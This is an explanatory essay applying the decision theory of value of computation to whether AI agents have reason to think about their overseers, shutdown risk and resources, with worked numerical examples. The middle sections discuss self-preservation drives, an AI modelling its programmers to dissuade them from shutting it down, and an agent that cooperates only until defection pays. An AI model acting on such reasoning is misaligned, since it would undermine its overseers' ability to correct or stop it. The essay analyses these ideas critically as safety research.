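# The value-of-computation argument for thinking about overseers, shutdown and resources

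## How to measure what a piece of thinking is worth

The value-of-computation argument is about what an agent with limited time and hardware has reason to think about. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system running a long project. According to the argument, for almost any long-horizon goal, an agent can expect a high return on computation used to predict its overseers, the risk of shutdown or its access to resources. The argument does not require the agent to value power or survival for their own sake. If the argument succeeds, its conclusion follows from the ordinary theory of how to allocate scarce thinking time, and applies even to agents with harmless goals.

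An overseer is a person, group or system that can correct, restrict or stop the agent. Shutdown means that an overseer ends the agent's operation, either permanently or for the length of the project. A long-horizon goal is a goal whose value to the agent depends largely on events far in the future, such as growing a forest for timber. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. For example, someone saving for a house has an instrumental reason to save, even if they don't enjoy saving.

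"High return" is a quantitative claim, so it needs a measure. Decision theorists developed a measure of the value of information in the 1960s and soon extended it to thinking.

### What information is worth

In classical decision theory a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

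EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here a is the action, x runs over the possible outcomes, p is probability and u is utility.

Suppose an organiser must decide today whether to hold tomorrow's concert outdoors or in a hall, and puts the chance of rain at 30%.

| | Dry (70%) | Rain (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Hall | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With nothing more to go on, the organiser should choose outdoors, for an expected 70. Now let a forecaster who never errs offer to reveal tomorrow's weather before the choice. If the answer is "dry", the organiser stays outdoors and gets 100; if it is "rain", the organiser moves to the hall and gets 60. Before hearing the answer, the organiser can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice now:

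VOI = E[ max EU(a | what the agent learns) ] − max EU(a)

The forecast is therefore worth 88 − 70 = 18. Since this forecaster is never wrong, 18 is also the value of perfect information about the weather, so no other news about the weather can be worth more to this organiser.

If the outdoor stage had a roof, a wet concert there would be worth 65 instead of 0, and outdoors would beat the hall in either weather. The organiser would be just as unsure about the rain, and rain would still make an outdoor concert worse, by 35 points. But the forecast would be worthless, because the organiser would choose the outdoor stage whatever it predicted.

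Weak information can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose there is again no roof, and the forecaster is no longer infallible but right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. A forecast of rain then raises the chance of rain from 30% to about 63%, so the organiser moves indoors, and the forecast is worth 8.8. If the forecaster is right only 60% of the time, a forecast of rain raises the chance to just 39%. Outdoors is then worth 60.9 against 60 for the hall, so the organiser stays outdoors whatever the forecast, and the forecast is worth nothing.

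High stakes alone do not make a question worth answering, even when it concerns something enormously important to an agent. Only the differences between actions matter, so adding 1,000 to every figure in the table would not change any of these results.

### From information to computation

Deliberation is computation on what the agent already knows, without gathering new observations. Suppose the organiser has no forecaster but does have a week of air-pressure readings and a program that can turn them into a forecast as good as the 80% one. Running the program adds no observation, and the readings already determine its output. The run still has value because the organiser does not yet know that output. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper on decision theory with costly computation, uses the purer example of testing whether a number is prime. The digits settle the answer, yet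 someone looking at a long number may have no idea what it is. In the paper's framework, the decision maker chooses a program instead of an action, and the utility depends on both the program's output and the resources used to run it.

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the theory to 1968, when Matheson noted that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem and used the theory of information value that Howard had published two years earlier. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for controlling search in chess. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats both a step of search and a move on the board as decisions, each with its own utility.

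By 1991 Russell and Wefald had the general definition on which later work relies. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give it as follows. The value of a computation, for an agent in a given state of belief, is the expected improvement in its decision if it performs the computation and then goes on thinking optimally, minus the cost of all that thinking. The full quantity is hard to calculate because it takes in every later thought. The usual stand-in supposes that the agent will act straight after the one computation, which undervalues computations that pay off only in combination. In slightly simplified notation:

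VOC₁(c, b) = E[ max EU(a | b′) ] − max EU(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, c is the computation, and b′ is what the agent will believe after c has run. The agent does not know b′ in advance, so it averages over the possible results of c. The difference between the first two terms is the gross value of the computation, which has the same form as the value of information. Subtracting the cost gives the net value.

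The program has a gross value of 8.8 points for the organiser. If the hour it takes to run loses 3 points in other work left undone, its net value is 5.8 and the organiser should run it. If instead tickets cannot go on sale until the venue is settled, and the hour's delay loses 10 points whichever venue the organiser picks, the net value is −1.2 and the organiser should book the outdoor stage at once. With the roof in place, the gross value is zero, so the organiser should not run the program if doing so means losing any points.

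*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of the chapter in which Russell and Wefald develop the theory, lists two assumptions that simplify the cost term. The cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, and it is the same whichever action follows. These assumptions can fail, depending on the agent's circumstances. For example, an hour's delay may ruin one option and leave another unaffected.

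Games make the gross term easier to see. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, considers a program that has a best move so far, with estimated value α, and could spend more computation on some other move. The expected benefit is

∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over values of x above α

where p(x) is the probability density of the new estimate for the other move. Results below α contribute nothing, since the program would keep the move it already favours. Results above α contribute the margin by which they beat it. A computation therefore gains value when the estimate might move a long way, and when the rival move is already close behind the favourite. Russell calls a position in the search tree irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best, and such positions have an expected benefit of zero.

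The resulting program keeps running the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then makes the move that looks best. Russell tested it at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that examines positions in a fixed order, and both programs scored positions the same way. Against a search two moves deep, each side won eight games, and the selective program examined 9,280 positions while alpha-beta examined 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, the selective program won six of eight games and examined 76,371 positions, compared with about 4.6 million for alpha-beta. That sixty-fold reduction is hard to attribute to luck, although the games were few and the paper presents the results as preliminary.

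### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

An agent usually performs several computations, and each result affects what it should compute next, so the natural model is a decision process with several steps. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines a metalevel decision process as one "where the states are beliefs and the actions are computations". In Hay and colleagues' version, a state is the list of computation results so far, which fixes what the agent believes. From any state the agent may perform another computation, which reduces its total reward by c, or stop. Stopping ends the process and gives the agent the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point.

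Papers use two conventions for the value of stopping, which are easy to confuse. In the decision process of Hay and colleagues, stopping is worth as much as the best available action, which is 70 for the organiser who has computed nothing. Callaway and colleagues measure every computation by its improvement on that figure, so stopping has a value of computation of zero. Under both conventions, the agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a value of computation above zero, and act when none does.

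The value of a policy for thinking is the expected utility of the action the agent finally chooses, minus c times the expected number of computations. Hay and colleagues derive from this that an optimal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c. Perfect information was worth 18 points to the organiser, so if c is half a point, the optimal policy performs at most 36 computations on average.

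This limits the average number of simulations, but not the number in any individual case. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain option for a small penalty each time. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the agent is back where it began, and another simulation is again worth running. An unlucky agent can therefore lose more to these penalties than the decision was worth, without making a mistake at any step. Other problems have a maximum number of worthwhile simulations. If one option has a known success rate and the other's could be anything from 0 to 1, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, the optimal policy never runs more than 22 simulations.

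The same paper also shows that the value of an agent's fallback can change which question it should think about first, which bears on any claim that some questions are worth thinking about for almost every agent. Suppose an agent can choose among a gamble worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steady option worth 0.25 or 1.75 (each value equally likely in both cases), and a fallback of known value. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent would take the steady option, which averages 1. Learning how the gamble turns out has a gross value of 0.25, because half the time the gamble beats that average by 0.5. Learning the exact value of the steady option has a gross value of zero, since the agent would keep it even at 0.25. If the fallback is worth 1 instead, the gamble question is still worth 0.25, but the question about the steady option is worth 0.375, because the agent can switch to the fallback if the steady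 option turns out to be worth only 0.25. Hay and colleagues find the same reversal when they solve the full problem, with 0.2 deducted for each computation.

So the value of thinking about a question depends partly on the agent's other options. Whether the agent should take up the question also depends on which other questions it could use the same computation to think about. To help with such comparisons, Callaway and colleagues define the value of perfect information about part of what the agent is unsure of. In their running example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time for only a few simulations, each of which concerns one city. The gain from knowing everything about all the cities doesn't help much in choosing which simulation to run. The gain from knowing everything about one city, while remaining as uncertain as before about the rest,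 is the relevant upper limit on the value of thinking about that city.

### Where thinking and learning part ways

The value of computation has the same form as the value of information, but they differ in two ways that matter for the argument. The first is that deliberation brings no new data and can only draw out what the agent's evidence already implies. If the organiser's pressure readings support a forecast that is right 80% of the time, thinking about those readings can yield at most 8.8 points. The remaining 9.2 points of the value of perfect information require another observation.

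The other difference is that the definition of the value of computation includes cost. The value of information leaves out any cost of getting the information, and it is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned and choose as before. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that cost is included for computations because they may draw on the same resources as outward actions, such as time and energy, so thinking can use up something the agent could have used to act. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) accordingly splits the total value of a decision into the value of the policy the agent finds and the cost of finding it, so counting the cost never raises the total for a given policy.

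Gross value can therefore be zero or positive while net value is negative. Gross value never falls below zero if the agent's estimates are unbiased, so that its changes of mind are improvements on average, and if nobody reacts to the thinking itself. An overseer who can observe the thinking might well react to it.

Working out the net value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the problem they were meant to solve. Approximations can do well on small problems. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of computation from a few quantities that take little computation, including the one-step gross value and the value of perfect information. In a task where the program paid for each piece of evidence before betting on one of two outcomes,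 it came within about 5% of the best possible performance at every price they tried.

Russell and Subramanian propose a more radical remedy, in which designers look for the program that performs best on a given machine across all the situations it will meet, rather than the ideal train of thought in each one. An agent built that way might never calculate the value of a computation. It could just have a habit of thinking about the questions where thinking tends to help.

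## The argument, premise by premise

An agent can use the theory of metareasoning to estimate the value of any computation, but the theory does not identify a subject that is generally worth thinking about. The idea that overseers, shutdown and resources deserve special attention comes from a separate literature, on aims that help with many different goals.

### Aims that serve many goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His usual example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08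 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, similarly argues that systems would have reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) because more of these would help with almost any goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that achieving certain intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those aims. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can often act then to make success more likely, so it has an instrumental reason to survive, whether or not it values its own survival. But Bostrom adds that software agents may be able to make exact copies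 of themselves, so the survival of any one copy might matter little.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the value of resources mathematically. It divides a universe into regions and lets an agent act in each one, with some actions available only if the agent has certain resources. Extra resources can add to the agent's possible strategies but never remove any, so they cannot make its best strategy worse. They have positive value if the best strategy includes an action that the agent could not take without them. The agent takes the best feasible strategy without having to work out which one it is, so thinking has no value in the model.

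These works are mainly about what an agent has reason to do or acquire, not what it has reason to think about. No single work appears to state the value-of-computation argument in full, so the premises below are a reconstruction that combines the literature on convergent aims with the theory of metareasoning.

Parts of the connection appear in earlier writing. In his lecture, Omohundro expects AI systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, because a mistake could affect everything they do afterwards. He also expects them to remove their irrationalities only where this doesn't take too many resources. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists learning high-value facts as a convergent strategy. It also suggests that an agent that is going to think about technology should do so early, so that it can use the results more often.

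A 2025 forum post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, comes closer still, since it is about what an agent will think about. It describes an imaginary AI agent trained to reason through long tasks. After each subgoal the agent checks what the subgoal was for, and the same habit could lead it to ask why it follows its user's goals at all. The post gives an instrumental reason for such thinking, which is that an agent unsure of its goals may pursue the wrong ones. However, the post is about the agent's own goals rather than its overseers or the risk of shutdown.

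### The nine premises

Suppose a timber company uses a program to manage a plantation, and the program's goal is to have as much valuable timber as possible in forty years. The company can cut the program's budget or shut it down. The program must choose between planting oak, which would be worth more but needs decades of careful management, and pine, which grows well enough on its own. The argument is about agents in this position.

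1. The agent's success depends on its continued operation or its resources.
2. The agent is uncertain whether it will keep operating, or what resources it will have.
3. Which of the agent's available options is best depends on the answer.
4. Deliberation can improve the agent's forecast by enough to change its choice in some cases.
5. The expected gain from this deliberation is greater than its cost.
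6. The deliberation does not itself lead overseers to act in ways that leave the agent worse off.
7. Premises 1 to 6 hold for almost any long-horizon goal.
8. The agent gains more from this deliberation than it would from spending the same computation on any rival question.
9. Real AI systems allocate their thinking according to its value.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue for premise 1. By itself, this premise shows only that the stakes are high, as they were with rain in the concert example, where the stage had a roof. A forecast is useful only if premise 3 also holds. It does in the plantation example, because the program should plant oak if it will be there to manage the trees and pine if it won't.

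Premise 3 can also hold when premise 1 fails. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that humans remove once a system has completed its tasks. Such a system needs to keep operating only to get the barriers removed, but it could still have good reason to predict when its overseers will remove them. Dependence on continued operation is therefore a common reason for an agent to care what its overseers will do, but not the only possible one.

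Premise 2 assumes that the agent understands enough about its situation to be uncertain. According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, the agent must know that it is an AI running on a computer, and that it will take no more actions if the computer shuts down. To predict a shutdown, it must also see its programmers as agents with beliefs and goals. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that the agent must be able to reason from goals to actions across different subjects, and suggests that a rough grasp of the situation could come before any detailed understanding of the programmers' psychology. An agent without that rough grasp would never consider whether to think about shutdown, so it can't estimate the value of doing so. Some understanding of overseers therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as training or instructions, before the argument applies.

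Even an agent that understands its situation may have little to gain from deliberation. The plantation program could ask the company about its plans. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge, and here the overseers are the experts. If they know their own plans and answer honestly, an hour of inference from old budget reports adds almost nothing. If they haven't decided yet, the reports may contain only weak clues, which more thinking would not strengthen. Premise 4 is most plausible when the agent has useful evidence that it has not yet worked through.

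Premises 2, 3 and 4 explain where the gain in premise 5 comes from, so anyone who accepts premise 5 in a particular case has already accepted them. "Cost" in premise 5 has to mean only the direct costs of thinking, such as energy and delay. Premise 8 covers the other thinking that the agent gives up, so including it in premise 5 would count it twice.

Bostrom says that these drawbacks can make ignorance the better choice. His example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, since it now needs less complex information processing. The plantation program would be in a similar position if all its remaining work were routine.

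Thinking can also be harmful in itself. Bostrom points out that the standard result that information never has negative value depends on idealised assumptions, including that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. He says an agent might do better with less knowledge because of strategic commitments, signalling, or other people's preferences about what it knows. The timber company might react badly if it found that its program spends its time modelling the board of directors. Premise 6 sets such reactions aside.

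### Four conclusions of different strength

Premises 1 to 6 support the modest conclusion that thinking about overseers, shutdown or resources is sometimes worthwhile. The premises describe one agent making one decision. The plantation program could satisfy all six on the day before it plants the trees and fail the third a week later, when its remaining choices no longer depend on what the company does. Someone could accept this conclusion and still believe that such thinking is rarely worthwhile.

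Premise 7 extends the conclusion to almost any long-horizon goal. Testing it requires a definition of "almost any", and Arbital gives a rough one for claims of instrumental convergence. The definition covers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, in some simple programming language, that could serve as workable utility functions. A kind of strategy is convergent if it seems to include the best policy an agent could find for at least 90% of them. Arbital acknowledges that the 90% is arbitrary, and nobody is expected to count the programs. Under this definition, the claim applies to most goals by default but allows exceptions, such as Arbital's example of an agent with a limited task and a penalty for affecting the world more than necessary.

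By this standard, premise 7 is more demanding than the instrumental convergence thesis, which itself has critics. It requires the earlier premises to hold for the same goals. If premise 5 failed for a tenth of all goals and premise 6 failed for a different tenth, both would hold for only 80%. Even if self-preservation is convergent, estimating the risk of shutdown may not be useful. Suppose that making a backup copy takes so few resources and is so useful that an agent should do it whatever the risk. Self-preservation would then be convergent in the strongest sense, but estimating the risk would not help the agent decide whether to make the copy.

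With premise 8 added, the conclusion is that this thinking deserves priority. Arbital illustrates the problem with a traveller whose only aim is to reach San Francisco. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than doing nothing, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400. Similarly, an hour spent predicting the timber company's decisions might be better than doing nothing and still be a mistake, if an hour spent on tree disease would save more timber. The general version of this conclusion also requires this thinking to be more valuable than work on rival questions for almost any long-horizon goal.

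The comparison can change as the agent thinks. The first hour on the company's plans may settle whether to plant oak or pine, while a tenth may add very little, so premise 8 could be true at first and later become false. A question may also have priority only because nothing else is worth doing. Bostrom imagines an agent whose entire goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32, with steeply diminishing returns, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. An agent that had finished everything else might think about its overseers for hours for the same reason, so the time it spent would be weak evidence that the subject was important.

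Premise 9 turns a claim about good reasons into a prediction about what AI systems will do. Bostrom offers some support, since he expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. The system would not need a special drive to think about oversight. Arbital compares this to aeroplane passengers, who all bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, without any separate urge to buy tickets.

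A system could also acquire the right habits without recognising the reasons for them. Arbital describes a case in which programmers give a system more computing power, the system then does better at its goals, and training reinforces whatever behaviour led to the extra power. Habits of thought could develop similarly if training rewarded their results. But training can only reinforce thinking that helped during training, which might not be the thinking that would help over forty years. So an AI system could have strong reasons to think about its overseers but never do it, or could think about them constantly when it has little to gain.

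### Predicting overseers and resisting them

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then the robot should try to avoid being turned off. This goes directly from a reason to care about shutdown to a reason to prevent it. The nine premises support only a forecast, and what the agent should do with it depends on its goal and options. If the plantation program expects a shutdown, it can plant pine and leave clear instructions for whoever takes over. That produces more timber than neglected oak would and does not interfere with the company's decision.

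An argument for resistance would need further premises. The agent must have a way to resist that it expects to work, and the expected gain must exceed what the agent would lose if its overseers found out. Its goal must also not count against resisting. An agent whose goal is to serve its overseers would fail the last condition, but it would still have reason to predict them. For example, it might need to predict which plans they would reject, or whether they are about to end a project that it should first leave in a safe state.

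Arbital suggests that an AI that can model its programmers' beliefs and goals might start to consider how to make them decide against shutting it down. But an AI trying to hand over its work in good order would need much the same model to judge when a shutdown was coming. Finding that a system models its overseers therefore does not establish how it will use the model.

An agent that cooperates now may later stop. Bostrom warns that an agent may promote human welfare only because that is currently the best way to achieve some other goal, and that it would behave differently once it expected another approach to work better. Such an agent could use its predictions about overseers to cooperate with them well, and later to judge when cooperation no longer served its goal.

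## A worked example with a possible shutdown and an uncertain budget

Suppose an AI agent is running a research project that takes several months, and its overseers may halt it before it finishes. The finished research is worth 100 to the agent, and a halted project is worth nothing without interim reports. Writing these reports reduces the agent's payoff by 10 whether or not the project is halted, but preserves results worth 60 if it is. These figures are illustrative.

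| | Run finishes | Overseers halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Press on without reports | 100 | 0 |
| Write interim reports | 90 | 50 |

Let p be the probability of a halt. Pressing on has an expected utility of 100 − 100p, and writing reports has an expected utility of 90 − 40p. The two are equal when 60p = 10, or p = 1/6 (about 17%). The agent should press on if the risk is lower than that and write reports if it is higher. Neither choice makes a halt less likely, so the agent is only deciding how to prepare for one.

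*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives a medical example with the same structure. A computer assistant must decide whether to recommend a ventilator for a 75-year-old patient who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and she gets no ventilator, she may suffer cardiac arrest. If they are not failing, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The assistant should recommend the ventilator only if the chance of respiratory failure is above a switching probability.

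### What a perfect forecast is worth

With a perfect forecast, the agent would write reports only when a halt was coming. It would get 100 if the run was going to finish and 50 if it wasn't, so before hearing the forecast it can expect 100 − 50p. Subtracting the value of the best choice without a forecast gives the value of the forecast:

- 50p, if p is at most 1/6
- 10 − 10p, if p is at least 1/6

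Below the switch, the agent would otherwise press on, so the forecast helps only if a halt is coming. In that case, the agent writes reports and ends up with 50 points instead of 0. Above the switch, the agent would otherwise write reports, so the forecast helps only if the run is going to finish. In that case, the agent skips the reports and ends up with 10 more points.

A perfect forecast is therefore worth 0.5 when the chance of a halt is 1%, 8 when it is 20%, and 1 when it is 90%. At 1%, the agent already makes the right choice 99 times out of 100. At 90%, it writes unnecessary reports one time in ten, but that mistake loses little value. If the agent were already certain whether a halt would come, the forecast would be worth nothing, even though a halt would still destroy half or more of the project's value.

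This supports premise 2, which says that the agent is uncertain whether it will keep operating. But the argument needs a stronger premise. An agent with a 1% risk of shutdown is uncertain, but it should not think about the risk if doing so lowers its score by one point, even if it would get a perfect forecast.

More uncertainty does not always make a forecast more valuable, either. The agent is most uncertain when a halt is as likely as not, but a perfect forecast is then worth only 5. The value peaks at about 8.3, when p = 1/6. The peak is at a low probability because the agent loses 50 if it is halted before writing reports, but only 10 if it writes them unnecessarily. At 50%, it would write the reports even without a forecast, so it is already protected against the larger loss. *Information Systems in Management Science*, an article in the journal *Interfaces*, reports that Andrew Vazsonyi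 had used an example in 1979 to show that the value of information need not follow the amount of uncertainty it removes.

A bidding problem that Howard introduced in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), shows how large the gap can be. A company is bidding for a contract and does not know what the work will cost or how low its competitors will bid. In the dollar version that Matheson used in 1968, the cost could be anything from zero to $1 million and the lowest competing bid anything from zero to $2 million. Learning the cost would add about $10,400 to the company's expected profit, and learning the lowest competing bid would add about $281,000. The range of possible bids is only twice as wide, but the information is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the lowest competing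 bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost gives it much less control.

The research agent also has little control. It loses 100 if it is halted before writing any reports, but a perfect forecast is never worth more than 8.3, because the agent can recover only some of that loss. The forecast's value also depends on how much the agent gives up to write the reports. If it gave up 1 instead of 10, it would write them at any risk above 1/60, and at a 20% risk a perfect forecast would be worth only 0.8. If it gave up 50, it would continue without writing them at a 20% risk, and the forecast would be worth 2. At that risk, the forecast is worth the most, 9.6, when the agent gives up 12, because writing the reports and continuing without them are then equally good.

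### When the forecast comes from thinking

The agent is unlikely to get a perfect forecast by deliberating. Suppose that, by working through what it already knows about its overseers, it can get one that is right with probability q, whether or not a halt is coming. Let the chance of a halt be 20%. If the agent doesn't deliberate, it should write reports, which has an expected value of 82.

If the agent follows the forecast, there are four possible outcomes:

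- The run is going to finish and the forecast is right. The agent presses on and gets 100.
- The run is going to finish and the forecast is wrong. The agent writes reports and gets 90.
- A halt is coming and the forecast is right. The agent writes reports and gets 50.
- A halt is coming and the forecast is wrong. The agent presses on and gets 0.

Weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.8 × [100q + 90(1 − q)] + 0.2 × 50q = 72 + 18q

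This is greater than 82 only if q is above 10/18, or about 0.556. A less accurate forecast leaves the expected value at 82, so it is worth nothing, like the 60% weather forecast in the concert example. This is an instance of a more general result about small amounts of information.

When q is 0.8, the expected value is 86.4, so the thinking has a gross value of 4.4. A forecast of a halt raises the risk from 20% to 50%, and a forecast of no halt lowers it to about 6%. Only a forecast of no halt changes the agent's choice, since the agent would have written reports if it had no forecast. If the thinking uses resources worth 5, its net value is −0.6, and the agent should start writing reports without thinking further.

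A perfect forecast would be worth 8, which is more than the cost of 5. But the value of perfect information is a poor guide to whether the agent should think, because an imperfect forecast would have to be right more than five times in six to be worth 5. Even then, premises 6 and 8, about overseers' reactions and rival questions, would have to hold.

The next table compares a perfect forecast with one that is right 80% of the time.

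| Chance of a halt | Best choice without a forecast | Gross value of a perfect forecast | Gross value of an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Press on | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | Press on | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 16.7% | Either | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 20% | Write reports | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 50% | Write reports | 5.0 | 0 |
| 90% | Write reports | 1.0 | 0 |

The 80% forecast has value only when the chance of a halt is between about 5% and 44%. It is never worth more than 5, so an agent that gives up 5 to do the thinking at best breaks even. Near-certainty is a problem for premise 4 as well as premise 2, because a nearly certain agent needs much better evidence to change its mind. The forecast must be right more than 95% of the time to justify acting on a warning when the chance of a halt is 1%, and about 98% of the time to justify no longer writing reports when the chance is 90%.

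Deliberation can end in a probability rather than a yes-or-no forecast. The assistant that Horvitz and colleagues studied calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a network of medical facts. The finished calculation would give the exact probability that the evidence supports, but whether the patient has respiratory failure would still be uncertain. Horvitz and colleagues call the gain from having that final probability immediately the expected value of perfect computation.

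For the research agent, the value of perfect computation can be well below the value of perfect information. Suppose a full analysis of the evidence would put the chance of a halt at either 5% or 35%, and the agent thinks these results equally likely. Its current estimate is the average, 20%. At 5% it would press on, for an expected 95, and at 35% it would write reports, for an expected 76. The average of these values is 85.5, so the full analysis is worth 3.5, compared with 8 for perfect information. If the possible results were 18% and 22%, the analysis would be worth nothing, because both are above the switching point and the agent would write reports either way.

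An agent can often stop before the analysis is complete. Horvitz and colleagues used a method that keeps an upper and a lower limit on the final probability and narrows the gap between them as it runs. On a 1980s computer, a typical calculation on a network of 37 medical variables halved the gap about every 36 seconds. In their sample cases, the limits could settle the decision well before the calculation reached the final probability. The research agent could use the same stopping rule. Once it knows the final figure will be between 20% and 30%, it should write reports, because no value in that range would change its choice.

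The bidding problem shows that a cruder analysis can be better because it costs less. In the 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, Matheson compares several studies the company could use to learn about its own costs. Without any of them, its expected profit is $281,250. The prices of the studies are hypothetical.

| Way of studying the cost of the work | Gross gain | Price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
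| Build a prototype and learn the exact cost | $10,417 | $20,000 | −$9,583 |
| Carry out a complete analysis | $3,472 | $3,000 | $472 |
| Run a simulation with three samples | $2,270 | $1,450 | $820 |

The simulation has the smallest gross gain but the largest net gain. Each further sample costs $350, and a fourth would add only $310 to the expected profit, so the company should stop at three.

### Larger stakes

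Long-horizon goals can involve very large stakes, which may seem to make premise 5 easy to satisfy. Suppose the only cost of the 80% forecast is 5 points of electricity. If every payoff in the research example were 1,000 times larger, the forecast's gross value would rise from 4.4 to 4,400, and its net value would rise from −0.6 to 4,395. Making the payoffs just 14% larger would make the thinking worthwhile.

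But the loss from thinking can grow with the project. Suppose the 5 points are lost to delay, and the delay always takes away 5% of what the finished project is worth. If the payoffs are 1,000 times larger, the delay loses 5,000 points and the net value is −600. Multiplying the gain and the loss by the same number can never make a negative net value positive. Larger stakes therefore help the argument only if the loss from thinking grows more slowly than the value of the project.

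In the bidding problem, the prototype was the worst choice for the small contract, but it would be the best if the contract were ten times as large and the prices stayed the same. Its net gain would be about $84,000, compared with about $32,000 for the complete analysis and $21,000 for the three-sample simulation. However, building a prototype means gathering new observations, so a larger project may give an agent more reason to investigate or ask questions without giving it more reason to deliberate.

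Delay can do little harm even if the loss is proportional to the stakes. An hour is about one part in 350,000 of the timber program's forty years, and losing that share of the forest's value would hardly matter. An hour's delay would matter much more if the planting season ended that night, because the loss depends on what the agent could have done with the time.

Delay may also reduce the value of only one option. In the model of Horvitz and colleagues, waiting reduces the benefit of a ventilator for a patient whose lungs are failing but doesn't harm a patient who never needed one. The research agent's position is similar if time spent thinking leaves less time for writing. Suppose that reports started after an hour's thought preserve results worth 50 instead of 60. With a 20% risk of a halt and an 80% forecast, the expected value of thinking first is 84.8, compared with 82 for writing reports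 at once. The gross value of the thinking falls from 4.4 to 2.8, and the switching point moves from 1/6 to 1/5. If the project and everything the reports could preserve were worth 1,000 times more, this loss would also be 1,000 times larger.

A larger project may also not be worth proportionally more to the agent. The payoffs in these examples are utilities, so twice the number is twice as good by definition. If they were instead amounts of research, and the agent's utility were the square root of the amount, the agent would be risk-averse. It would prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. Multiplying all the amounts by 1,000 would multiply its utilities by only about 32.

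The same agent would also start writing reports at a lower risk, about 7% instead of 17%. When the initial risk is 20%, a forecast of no halt that is 80% accurate lowers it to about 6%, which is barely low enough to justify continuing. A forecast that was worth 4.4 to the original agent is therefore worth almost nothing to this one. But greater risk aversion can make information either more or less valuable, according to a 1981 result by Hilton cited in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in the journal *Decision Analysis*.

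The same paper proves that when risk-averse agents compare how much information is worth in different decisions, the result can depend on how they measure its value. In one example, one department can refuse a bet or accept an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. A second department can take a certain $1,000 or accept a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For some moderately cautious organisations, knowing the bet's outcome in advance would increase expected utility more in the first department, yet they should pay more for that information in the second. The two measures are guaranteed to agree about every set of decisions only if utility rises linearly with money.

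### An uncertain budget

Premise 1 also covers resources. Suppose an agent must commit to a research plan before its overseers decide how much computing power it will get. A large plan works well if the agent gets a lot of computing power and badly if it gets little, while a small plan works equally well in both cases.

| | Large allotment | Small allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Large plan | 100 | 20 |
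| Small plan | 60 | 60 |

Let r be the probability of the large allotment. The large plan has an expected utility of 20 + 80r, so it beats the small plan when r is above one half. If the allotments are equally likely, both plans are worth 60. With a perfect forecast, the agent would get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80, so the forecast is worth 20. If the large allotment has a probability of 0.9, the agent can expect 92 by choosing the large plan without a forecast. A perfect forecast would raise this to 96, so it is worth only 4.

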